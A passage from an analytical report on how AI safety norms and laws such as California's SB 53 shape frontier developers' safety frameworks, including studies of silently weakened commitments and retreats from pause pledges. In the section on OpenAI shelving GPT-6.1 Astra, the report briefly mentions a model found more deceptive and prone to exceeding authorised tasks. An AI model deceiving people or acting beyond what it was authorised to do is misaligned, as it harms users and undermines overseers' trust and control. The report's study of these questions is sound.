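Here b is the benefit of choosing the option a person prefers, and p is the maximum penalty for choosing differently from others. The model predicted that groups would change if the threshold was below about 35 percent, and it was correct for 96 percent of groups.

If b is 1 and p is 5, the threshold is 40 percent, so the old norm should survive. If a law halved p, the penalty for being out of step, the threshold would fall to 30 percent and the group should change. For a developer, that penalty might be the business it loses by testing for longer than its rivals. A law could reduce that loss by making the rivals test for longer too.

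Andreoni and colleagues also let some groups set the penalties themselves. These groups set the penalties too high and kept a norm that had become bad for them. An industry left to itself might also keep a poor safety practice after most of its members would prefer a better one. However, companies can negotiate openly, which the participants could not do.

### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks began with a single company, more than two years before SB 53 took effect.

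| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the first version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and days later sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others publish frameworks around the deadline set in Seoul |
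| August 2025 | The European Commission names the first signatories of the EU Code of Practice |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign a voluntary safety agreement at the White House |

In *Silent Revision*, a study of how these frameworks change, Zhu (2026) counted twelve developers that had one, the same number METR counted in December 2025. The practice seems to have spread to just over half of the companies that promised it and then stalled, even though SB 53 took effect between the two counts. There may have been few companies left for the law to influence.

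Developers split more sharply over the EU Code. Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Microsoft, IBM and the German start-up Aleph Alpha. No Chinese developer was on the first list. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it restricted innovation and set Europe "down the wrong path". According to TechInformed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest of the Code as "overreach". xAI must therefore show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

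These refusals are weak evidence of whether developers accept safety frameworks, since Meta had published its own six months earlier and xAI accepted the only chapter that deals with severe risks. Many of the companies that signed probably don't train models powerful enough for that chapter to apply, so their signatures are also weak evidence that they support it.

In July 2025 Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, announced that its requirements would codify voluntary agreements by leading developers and create a level playing field. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, linked to the Seoul commitments.

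### Cascade, pressure or influence

The order in which companies published their frameworks fits a cascade. Anthropic published first, OpenAI followed three months later, and Google DeepMind five months after that. Each framework also gave the next company a template, which made publishing easier. But the same order could have arisen if the companies had ignored one another and responded to governments at different speeds.

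Government deadlines better explain when developers adopted safety practices. President Biden's executive order on AI and the first international AI safety summit, held in the UK, both came between the publication of Anthropic's framework and OpenAI's. Google DeepMind published its framework just before the Seoul summit, and several others waited for the deadline set there. The first signatures to the EU Code became public on 1 August 2025, the day before the AI Act's duties began to apply. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that companies that declined to sign would miss out on legal certainty. Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). A year later, two days before the Commission gained the power to issue fines, *OpenAI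 aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had explained how its practices matched the Code.

The White House agreement of September 2026 also looks more like a response to shared pressure than a cascade. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it together after a meeting with President Trump. It concerns independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Signing together does mean that no company has to go first, which a norm might need.

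But government pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Companies faced no penalty for missing the Seoul deadline, and several missed it. Those that met it may have cared more about keeping a public promise or expected binding laws sooner.

Companies also influenced the laws. CSIS suggests that the Seoul commitments emerged from weeks of negotiation with AI firms. In 2025 Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework and offered it to legislators as a model. This influence may help explain why state bills that mirrored industry practice passed while more demanding ones failed. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. New York's RAISE Act originally prohibited developers from deploying models that posed too great a risk, but legislators removed that provision,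 along with mandatory outside evaluations.

This pattern is good evidence that industry practice limited what lawmakers could require, but there are exceptions. The governor objected in his veto message that SB 1047 overlooked smaller models that might be just as dangerous, which is not a complaint that the bill asked too much. The Illinois law does require outside evaluations. Companies also weren't the only influence. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which many of the same researchers and campaigners worked on the state bills and the EU Code. For example, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led one of the groups that drafted the Code.

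CSIS also suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on other legislatures, because bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it once its final terms were known. Laws may therefore spread in a cascade too. This would help developers because they could use similar procedures in each state, but it could make a stricter standard harder to introduce if each state waits for another to go first.

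Most likely, Anthropic's policy gave other developers and governments a model to copy, government deadlines prompted most of the later adopters to follow, and lawmakers then required what the leading companies already did. If so, lawmakers have so far codified the practice of publishing frameworks more than they have spread it. The early adopters may still have acted partly to head off regulation.

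### How a practice can unravel

In Granovetter's basic model, no one leaves after joining, but he pointed out that people also have thresholds for leaving. Someone bored by a lecture may stay until enough others have walked out.

In the earlier example of ten developers with evenly spread thresholds, losing an early adopter does much more damage than losing a late one if each developer keeps its framework only while as many others have one as it needed in order to publish. If J, the most reluctant, drops its framework, the others all keep theirs, because even developer I needs only eight others. But if A drops its framework, J no longer has the nine others it needs, so it drops its own. That leaves developer I with seven others instead of eight, and the rest follow in turn until no frameworks are left. If E drops its framework instead, F through J follow, but A, B, C and D keep theirs.

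A law can limit the damage without binding every developer. If A dropped its framework but the law required F to keep its own, B, C, D and E would still see enough other developers with frameworks to keep theirs. Five frameworks would survive, although the law bound only F. This is one way a regulatory backstop could support a norm among companies it never punishes.

Real developers would probably retreat more slowly than this. They have already written their frameworks and hired people to apply them, and withdrawing one would attract bad publicity. They may also care more about some rivals than others. A retreat by Anthropic could matter more than one by Naver, a South Korean internet company that also has a framework, because Anthropic was the first to adopt one and its models compete directly with those of OpenAI and Google.

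SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to withdraw its safety framework, but allows it to weaken the contents. Developers that retreat are therefore more likely to weaken their promises than to remove the document. Zhu found that 75 percent of the changes traced between versions weakened or removed a commitment. If a leading developer drops an expensive test from its framework, its rivals can legally drop the same test from theirs.

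## Whether AI companies keep the commitments they publish

When a published promise becomes burdensome, a company can keep it, break it or rewrite it. That choice is better evidence of a norm's strength than the promise itself, because promises are easy to make. Outsiders rarely have the evidence to prove that a company broke a promise about internal testing, but they can compare successive versions of its safety framework to see which promises it dropped.

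### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, for example, to search their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased models from theft and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. The White House set no penalty for breaking these promises and no procedure for checking whether companies kept them, so the companies' later conduct should show roughly what promises achieve without direct enforcement.

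Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They scored all 16 companies using only information that the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company earned full marks. Scores were exceptionally low for protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could use to run a copy of the model. The average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

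The scores may understate how well companies behaved. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that it broke one. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. Apple had only five months between signing and the end of the study.

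But the scores probably overstate what the commitments changed. A company could earn points for advancing AI safety research or supporting AI education, which many companies would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues did not try to measure what companies would have done without the commitments.

The six highest scores, all at least 60 percent, went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. We would expect this if norms are strongest in a small group of rivals who know one another. But these companies also had the most staff to write reports and probably the most to lose from new legislation, so their resources or the threat of legislation could explain their scores equally well.

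Public evidence may have become scarcer since then. Zhu reports that developers' disclosure rose and then fell across successive editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the most recent from 2025. A company that discloses less would score lower on Wang and colleagues' indicators even if it tested its models just as carefully. The decline came before SB 53 took effect, so we can't use it to judge whether the law has made companies more open.

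Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on what they have done to meet their commitments, perhaps six months after making them. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates the newer White House agreement to 29 September 2026. On that schedule, its six signatories would report in March 2027.

### How companies rewrite their safety frameworks

Zhu's September 2026 study compared twelve pairs of consecutive safety framework versions from seven companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Naver. Zhu traced 710 commitments, counting each commitment once for every pair it appeared in. Zhu called a change "material" if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, how much the company would disclose or what would follow from a test result. Zhu did not count rewording alone as a material change.

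For eight of the pairs, the company had published its own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. Suppose an invented company makes five material changes:

| Change to the framework | Wording in the company's account | Classification |
|---|---|---|
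| Adds a yearly outside audit | "We have added a yearly outside audit" | Announced |
| Tests every six months instead of every three | "We now test every six months instead of every three" | Announced |
| Makes expert review optional | "We have revised our rules on expert review" | Partially announced |
| Raises the level of risk at which it delays a release | "We have refined our release thresholds" | Partially announced |
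| Drops a promise to publish test results | None | Silent |

On a strict reading, a change is silent unless the account makes clear what changed, so the company's silent revision rate is 3 out of 5, or 60 percent. On a lenient reading, a change is silent only if the account doesn't mention it even vaguely, so the rate is 1 out of 5, or 20 percent. For the 392 material changes in the real documents, the strict rate was 64 percent and the lenient rate 30 percent. About a third of the changes were silent only on the strict reading, because companies named the general subject but left readers to work out what had happened to the commitment.

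When Google DeepMind revised its commitments in September 2025, it described one change only vaguely. One of its danger thresholds had been a model that substantially accelerated AI progress, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version removed the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. In April 2025, OpenAI left a change out of its twelve-item changelog entirely. It had replaced a promise of continued access for outside researchers and governments with a clause that left outside evaluation to its own discretion.

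Companies sometimes changed a framework without giving it a new version number. Most of the edits Zhu found in nine replaced files were trivial, such as spelling corrections. But in March 2025 Meta replaced its framework, labeled 1.1, with a file that had the same label but covered only models that exceeded the most capable existing ones. The earlier file had also covered models that matched them.

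Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 commitments, and counting every addition as a strengthening lowers that share to about 48 percent. Zhu counted changes that both tightened and loosened a commitment as weakenings, and excluding those cases lowers the 75 percent to 70. Even so, companies loosened about 43 percent of the commitments in the earlier versions, so a framework that has grown longer may well be less demanding.

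Companies were also less clear about changes that weakened their frameworks. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 percent and 30 percent. Companies therefore mentioned the subjects of weakenings and strengthenings about equally often, but were more often vague about the weakenings. The pattern held in seven of the eight pairs, though some of those pairs contained only two or four strengthenings.

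Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about new measures. If some of the vagueness was deliberate, it suggests that companies expected disapproval. That would point to a norm if they expected it from other researchers, or to deterrence if they expected it from customers and regulators.

Anthropic's Claude models made the initial classifications and most of the later checks. Zhu, the only author, wrote the coding rules, knew the hypothesis, and settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the documents independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments and found slightly lower rates of silence and weakening but the same overall pattern. They often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, so the 64 percent figure is less reliable than the 30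 percent one.

Using Claude also raises a possible conflict of interest, because Anthropic's framework was among those studied. There is no obvious sign that the models favoured it. Excluding Anthropic's two revisions would lower the share of weakenings from 75 to 67 percent.

### What changed when revision became a legal matter

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. A simple test of the law is whether revisions became clearer after that date, and they did not. The strict silent revision rate was 60 percent for the three revisions before it and 67 percent for the five after. Across all twelve pairs, the share of traced changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly, from 78 to 72 percent.

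These differences cannot show what effect the law had, because there are too few revisions and they come from different companies. OpenAI's only traced revision came before the law took effect, while Meta's, Microsoft's and Naver's came after. The comparison also includes documents that California may be unable to enforce, such as Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, so a vague announcement about one of them might not break any rule.

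Anthropic's separate compliance framework is better evidence of the law's influence. In it, the company promises to publish a changelog, with justifications, within thirty days of any material update. Zhu found that this passage follows SB 53's wording almost exactly. Anthropic wrote the framework to comply with the law, so the law clearly shaped this promise. A company trying to avoid a penalty might copy the wording this closely, but so would a lawyer who simply wanted to follow the law correctly.

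Zhu sees the changelog as a voluntary step beyond SB 53, which requires only a justification. However, the EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, calls for a changelog explaining how and why signatories changed their frameworks. Anthropic may therefore have promised the changelog to satisfy both sets of rules with one document. It has also removed the three earlier versions of its framework from its website, so readers cannot check its list of changes against the old text.

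The law had less influence on the substance of Anthropic's promises. When the company revised its compliance framework in July 2026, it said it changed a threshold for automated AI research to match an update to its voluntary policy. In effect, Anthropic set the threshold itself and then copied it into the document that California can enforce.

Microsoft may have lowered a standard to match the law. In its first framework, it promised to discuss possible improvements every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months "to align with regulatory obligations", according to its changelog. SB 53 and the EU Code both call for a yearly review. This is one minor commitment, but it suggests that a legal minimum can give a company a respectable reason to do less than it had voluntarily promised.

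xAI's revisions raise a more direct question about compliance. Zhu found no published account of any of its four revisions, including one in June 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. That revision contained 44 material changes by Zhu's definition, 24 of which loosened a commitment. In one of them, xAI dropped a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a particular test and substituted a general statement about acceptable risk.

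If California also considered these changes material, xAI would have had thirty days to publish a justification. Zhu does not accuse the company of breaking the law. The law's definition of a material change is unclear, and Zhu may have missed an explanation published elsewhere. Still, if the state takes no action over such a visible apparent gap, developers may reasonably conclude that it will not investigate less visible ones.

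### The retreat from promises to pause

A promise to pause costs a company far more than a promise to publish a document, because it could mean losing months of sales. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges of this kind. The Index and Zhu each compare documents to show how three of these pledges changed.

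| Company | Earlier promise | Later promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To pause training or delay release if its safety measures fell behind its models (2023) | To delay if it is ahead of its rivals, but only while it believes it has a significant lead (February 2026) |
| OpenAI | To release only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards (December 2023) | To require safeguards for riskier models, with the option to adjust them if a rival releases such a model without comparable ones (April 2025) |
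| Meta | Not to release a model rated "high" risk (February 2025) | To release such a model if tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate (April 2026) |

Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, and that strict precautions by one company could be counterproductive if others did not follow. If a careful company stopped and a careless one took the lead, the world might be no safer. Anthropic said it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment". The argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company that wants to keep selling its models. Most of it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise.

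OpenAI also cited the risk from other developers as a reason to let itself relax safeguards. Before relaxing one, it must judge that doing so does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the rival developer's. It still promises to halt development of a model that reaches "Critical", its highest danger level, until it has specified adequate safeguards.

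Meta's change is smaller than it looks, because its earlier framework already required staff to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk. Meta also disclosed the change in its changelog. The institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

A panel of seven outside experts graded the companies for the index, mostly on public evidence, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Those views are a good reason for caution about the grades, none of which was higher than a C+. They matter less for the weakened pledges, because anyone can compare the old and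 new wording.

Anthropic dropped its promises to pause in two steps. In October 2024 it replaced its general promise to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. A narrower promise to pause training over security remained until February 2026, when Anthropic removed it and explained at length why it was giving up such commitments.

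By then SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks. Anthropic had argued in December 2025 that the law would prevent developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. Anthropic did drop this commitment openly, but SB 53 probably had little to do with that, because the promise was in the voluntary policy and Anthropic had explained other changes to that policy before the law existed. The law also didn't stop Anthropic from dropping the promise, since it doesn't require developers to promise a pause.

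Reviewers for the institute complained that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If they mean that Anthropic's retreat caused the others, the dates only partly support them. OpenAI added its exception ten months before Anthropic's main change, and Meta revised its framework six weeks after it. The companies may instead have faced the same pressure as their models approached the danger levels the companies had set.

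Deterrence easily explains the retreats, since no company faced a penalty for dropping a promise to pause, and keeping one was becoming more burdensome. But a weak norm would produce much the same behavior. A developer that stops believing its rivals would pause has less reason to pause itself, even if it still approves of pausing. Anthropic gave essentially this reason.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would stop only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on the same verifiable terms. None has promised to go first, which puts them in the position of the ten developers in the earlier threshold example who each waited for one other to act.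 A binding agreement with penalties might overcome this reluctance to go first.

The new frameworks are stronger in some respects. Anthropic now promises a roughly yearly outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures. Its board and an independent trust must also approve any decision to proceed that depends heavily on a comparison with competitors' risks. These additions make it easier to check whether Anthropic keeps its promises, but they don't make up for the lost pledge, because an auditor can find the company fully compliant with its new policy even if it never pauses.

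### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release that October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

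OpenAI's decision is some of the best evidence that a developer will make a substantial sacrifice for safety. OpenAI had already built the model, and its rivals were still releasing theirs. A company that treated safety tests only as paperwork would have found a way to pass the model. But OpenAI could have made the same decision for any of several reasons.

Fear of a fine under SB 53 is the least convincing explanation for why OpenAI held back the model. Releasing it might have violated the law if OpenAI had promised in its legal framework not to release a model with these faults. Even then, the fine would have been tiny compared with the sales at stake, and OpenAI could have argued that its framework allowed the release, as it did for GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The maximum fine was the same in February and September, so it cannot explain why OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex but held back the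 later model. The law might still have influenced the decision by giving OpenAI's staff an argument for delay.

California's investigation is a more plausible explanation for OpenAI's decision. The attorney general announced it in the same month, and general law exposed OpenAI to much larger losses than SB 53 did. If OpenAI had knowingly released a model that failed the company's alignment tests and the model had then caused harm, the test results would have been damaging evidence in court. However, the public reports do not establish whether OpenAI decided before or after it learned of the investigation.

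OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Businesses are unlikely to trust an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and another incident like the Hugging Face attack in July could have driven customers away. After that attack, OpenAI said it needed to strengthen its models' alignment, KQED reported. Releasing a model with worse alignment two months later would have embarrassed the company in front of customers and other researchers.

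Jain's explanation refers to company standards, not to a legal duty. If those standards were stricter than OpenAI's published framework, staff were enforcing rules that outsiders could not have held the company to. This would be good evidence of a professional norm inside OpenAI, and it would mean that weaker published promises do not always lead to weaker conduct. The public would also depend on standards that OpenAI can change without telling anyone.

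OpenAI kept its stricter approach after the shelving, and said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its requirements were slowing releases. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that same month, so the shelving probably cost it weeks of sales from a new model, not the years of investment behind it. Keeping a promise to stop until every serious risk was under control could cost far more. The investigation was still open in November, so OpenAI's continued caution does not show whether it would have been as careful without one.

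## How legal duties are put into practice inside companies

Before a law reaches a company's engineers, lawyers decide what it requires, managers decide how much money and staff time to spend on it, and a team turns those decisions into tests, software and documents. Any of these stages can change how the company behaves, but people can also settle for producing paperwork.

### From the statute to the engineer

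SB 53's whistleblower rules show how much room lawyers have to interpret legal duties. The Act gives extra protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this could include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. Until a court decides, each company's lawyers must choose an interpretation. Outside law firms help them by restating the rules as tasks for employers, as Greenberg Traurig does in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

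In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) followed the later stages at a startup that makes AI tools for industrial training. Jarvers was also the startup's AI governance officer. The company's products did not fall into the EU AI Act's high-risk category, but its managers wanted to prepare for future rules that might apply.

The researchers condensed the relevant parts of the Act into 14 requirements and worked with the company's chief technology officer to adapt them to the company. In November 2025, seven developers and a product owner spent 90 minutes comparing the requirements with their current work and proposing ways to meet them. They then charted each proposal by impact and effort. The proposals became a 12-month plan, and tasks from it went into the system the developers already used to organise their work.

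| Duty | What the developers thought | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Log what the system does | They already wanted logs to trace errors that customers reported | Installed monitoring software |
| Tell users they are dealing with AI | The product already did this | Checked and documented the existing design |
| Write technical documentation | It had "negligible" value beyond compliance | Planned diagrams and consolidated documents |

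The developers took a duty seriously when they thought it helped users or themselves. They put technical documentation and formal risk management in the "Money Pit" part of the chart because they thought these mainly served auditors. Legal uncertainty made this worse. The Act provides for a simpler documentation template for small companies, but the EU had not yet published one.

The law made the least difference where developers welcomed it, since they already wanted better logs and already told users about the AI. They probably would not have written the full documentation without the Act, but they expected to learn almost nothing from writing it. Regulators still need that documentation, because it is hard to prove that a company skipped a test if nobody recorded which tests it ran. Documentation may therefore be essential to deterrence even if engineers regard it as box-ticking.

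The study covered one small company, and one of the two researchers ran the programme they were studying. Some participants became more positive about regulation during the workshop, but seven of the eight still agreed afterwards that regulation competed with product quality for time and resources.

### Staff who use the law to win resources

Managers control the time and resources that staff have for responsible AI work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies handle issues such as fairness, privacy, transparency and safety in AI. More than 120 reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Staff described teams that were too small and deadlines that allowed only superficial tests, and some feared their work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise.

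Many of these staff argued for more support by telling managers that the company needed their work to operate in regulated markets. They cited both existing laws and laws that had not yet taken effect, such as the EU AI Act. The argument worked particularly well in companies that already had strong legal and compliance departments.

This suggests that threatening a company with penalties can give more influence to employees who already hold the norm. Suppose a safety researcher asks for two more engineers to test a model, and the manager refuses until a new law penalizes poor testing. The manager agrees because of the penalty, but the engineers do useful work because the researcher knew what to ask for and cared about the result. In a company with no such researcher, the manager might respond to the same law by buying document templates.

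The evidence for this comes mostly from what staff told researchers. Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments, so it can't show how much money or staff time people gained by making the argument. Several of the review's authors work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how people see corporate efforts. The review covers the whole industry, and a frontier developer may give its safety researchers more influence than an ordinary software company would.

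Companies also sometimes responded to regulation by adding requirements without providing the resources to meet them. In finance, healthcare and recruitment, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. Supporting this work was harder for startups than for large companies because startups were trying to survive.

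### What happens when developers don't know how to comply

Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested whether a written policy improves what developers produce. Their 194 participants were graduate students, most of whom had some experience in data science or software engineering. Each had about eight hours of work to do, writing explanations of how a hypothetical AI device worked in general and how it had reached a particular diagnosis. The device detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

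In the first experiment, 124 participants received a policy as guidance. Some got a single sentence, and others also got a detailed list of requirements. Some policies stated a purpose, such as preserving people's dignity, and others did not. These differences had little effect. Participants whose policy told them to describe the device's limitations were only slightly more likely to do so than those whose policy didn't mention it. Every group had some kind of policy, so the experiment does not show that guidance is useless. But it gives little reason to think developers will follow an instruction simply because it is in an official document.

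In the second experiment, the other 70 participants received the detailed policy, and their grades depended partly on following it. Compliance rose for almost every requirement, but only 47 percent explained how to report misuse or harm, and only 20 percent said what personal data the device had used.

Grading did little to make the explanations easier to understand. Across both experiments, the researchers judged that readers without expertise in machine learning probably could not understand 88 percent of them. The policy called for language a 13-year-old could read, but only four of the explanations of individual diagnoses met that standard. Many participants admitted they did not know how to write so simply. One complained that engineers should spend more time on "actual systems" than on documentation.

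The threat of a lower grade mainly improved what a grader could easily check, much as Becker's model predicts for fines. More encouragingly, graded participants were also more likely to explain how the device fitted into a patient's care, perhaps because the policy made them think about possible harms. However, they came from a different class and knew from the start who their readers would be, so grading may not explain the whole difference.

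Professional developers might do better with help from doctors and designers. But fines and the approval of colleagues can't produce good work if nobody on the team knows how to do it. An AI safety law can run into this problem if it requires a company to assess whether its model might deceive people before anyone has a reliable way to find out.

### How paperwork can become the legal standard

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that companies respond to vague laws with symbolic compliance and can also change what those laws mean in practice. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes how this happened with American laws against workplace discrimination.

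The Civil Rights Act of 1964 left unclear how employers could show that they treated people fairly. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal rules for discipline. As more companies did so, these became the accepted signs of a fair employer. Lawyers assured their clients that such measures would protect them, then made the same argument in court. Judges, many of whom had led organisations or represented large ones, began to treat the measures as evidence of fairness, even though no statute required them and nobody had shown that they worked. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the companies subject to the law help determine its meaning, and later developed the theory in a book, *Working Law* (2016).

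*When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, examined a representative sample of federal court opinions from the 35 years after the Act. It found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere existence of a policy or office that an employer had not discriminated, without asking whether the policy or office was adequate. They were more likely to do so when a case depended on the employer's intentions, which they could not observe directly. Krieger and colleagues then found that employers were much more likely to win when judges reasoned this way. Some of those employers may have had stronger cases, so the judges' deference may not explain the whole difference.

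Other research that Krieger and colleagues cite found that diversity training and networking programmes did little to improve the position of women and minorities. It also found that agreements holding a company to specific hiring or promotion targets and timetables increased the number of managers from both groups.

SB 53 may be even more prone to this problem because it asks developers to write their own standards from the start. A judge who cannot tell whether a company tested a model properly may instead look at whether it has a detailed safety framework, a risk committee and a head of safety. If so, other developers would copy those features whether or not they made models safer.

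California's attorney general has so far not accepted such signs. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, he treats the company's safety policies as promises it broke, which is the opposite of the deference Edelman found. No court has yet ruled on the case.

### Why vague privacy law gave privacy officers influence

Research on privacy gives a more hopeful account of vague laws. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), the legal scholars Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom others in the field considered leaders. American privacy law was patchy and focused mostly on telling customers how companies would use their data and getting their consent. Yet these officers also tried to prevent uses that customers would not expect. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed this to several pressures, including the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) growing role as a privacy regulator,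 privacy campaigners, the media and the market. The growth of a privacy profession also helped.

*Privacy on the Ground* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2024; first published in 2015) later extended the research to Germany, France, Spain and the UK. It found the strongest corporate practices in Germany and the United States, where the law was more ambiguous. Companies in France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, concentrated on compliance procedures. A likely reason is that a company cannot satisfy an active regulator with a checklist if it doesn't know what the regulator will object to next. It needs someone who can judge what customers and officials will consider unacceptable, and that person gains influence over its decisions.

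Edelman also studied vague law, but she found that it led to symbolic compliance. The two accounts are compatible if the effect of vague law depends on how closely officials look at a company's conduct. Judges who accept an anti-discrimination policy without examining it give the company no reason to do more than write one, whereas a privacy officer has reason to insist on real changes when a regulator investigates what happened to customers' data.

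The difference may also come from whom the researchers interviewed. Leading privacy officers are likely to work for companies that take privacy seriously, and they may overestimate their own influence. For *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) interviewed engineers and lawyers instead. Few of the engineers remembered meeting individually with a privacy specialist or lawyer to discuss their work. Many thought privacy meant giving users notice or encrypting their data. Waldman concluded that the privacy officers' broader ideas had not yet reached many of the people who designed products.

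However, Waldman found that companies that had faced strong regulatory intervention were better at building privacy into design. The findings were preliminary, but they suggest that enforcement can help specialists' norms spread to engineers. California's SB 53 leaves the contents of safety frameworks vague, much as American law left privacy vague, but the state has not yet sought a penalty under it. Safety staff therefore lack the active regulator that seems to have helped privacy officers.

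### Objecting, resigning and reporting

Employees whose managers ignore them can enforce a norm themselves. They can object internally, which does the company little harm if it listens. They can also resign publicly. Mission Local reports that an Anthropic researcher did so in 2026 over the risks of AI, months after the company's lead safeguards researcher left. A public resignation may embarrass the company and make it harder to recruit, but it also leaves the company with one fewer employee who cares about the norm.

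Employees can also report a company to the authorities, which raises its chance of punishment. Suppose 20 employees know that their company skipped a promised test, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If only three people know, the chance is about 14 percent. A strong norm among staff can therefore make deterrence work better, but it also gives a company a reason to share its secrets with fewer people. Real employees influence one another, so the first report may encourage others, or everyone may stay silent after one person is punished for reporting.

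Some employees already feared such punishment before SB 53. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly asked for protection against retaliation (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). One of them, William Saunders, told a Senate committee that people leaving OpenAI would lose their shares unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company.

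SB 53 prohibits companies from retaliating against covered employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. When someone uses a large developer's anonymous reporting channel, the company must update that person every month and the board every quarter, according to the Institute for Law & AI. This could help an employee whose manager would otherwise hide the problem from the company's leaders.

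Critics say the Act protects too few people. The San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts covered contractors and board members, but amendments in September 2025 limited the new protections to employees in certain safety roles. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said AI companies had worried about bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets. American laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors too, and let them report any safety hazard. Excluding contractors leaves a serious gap because AI companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models.

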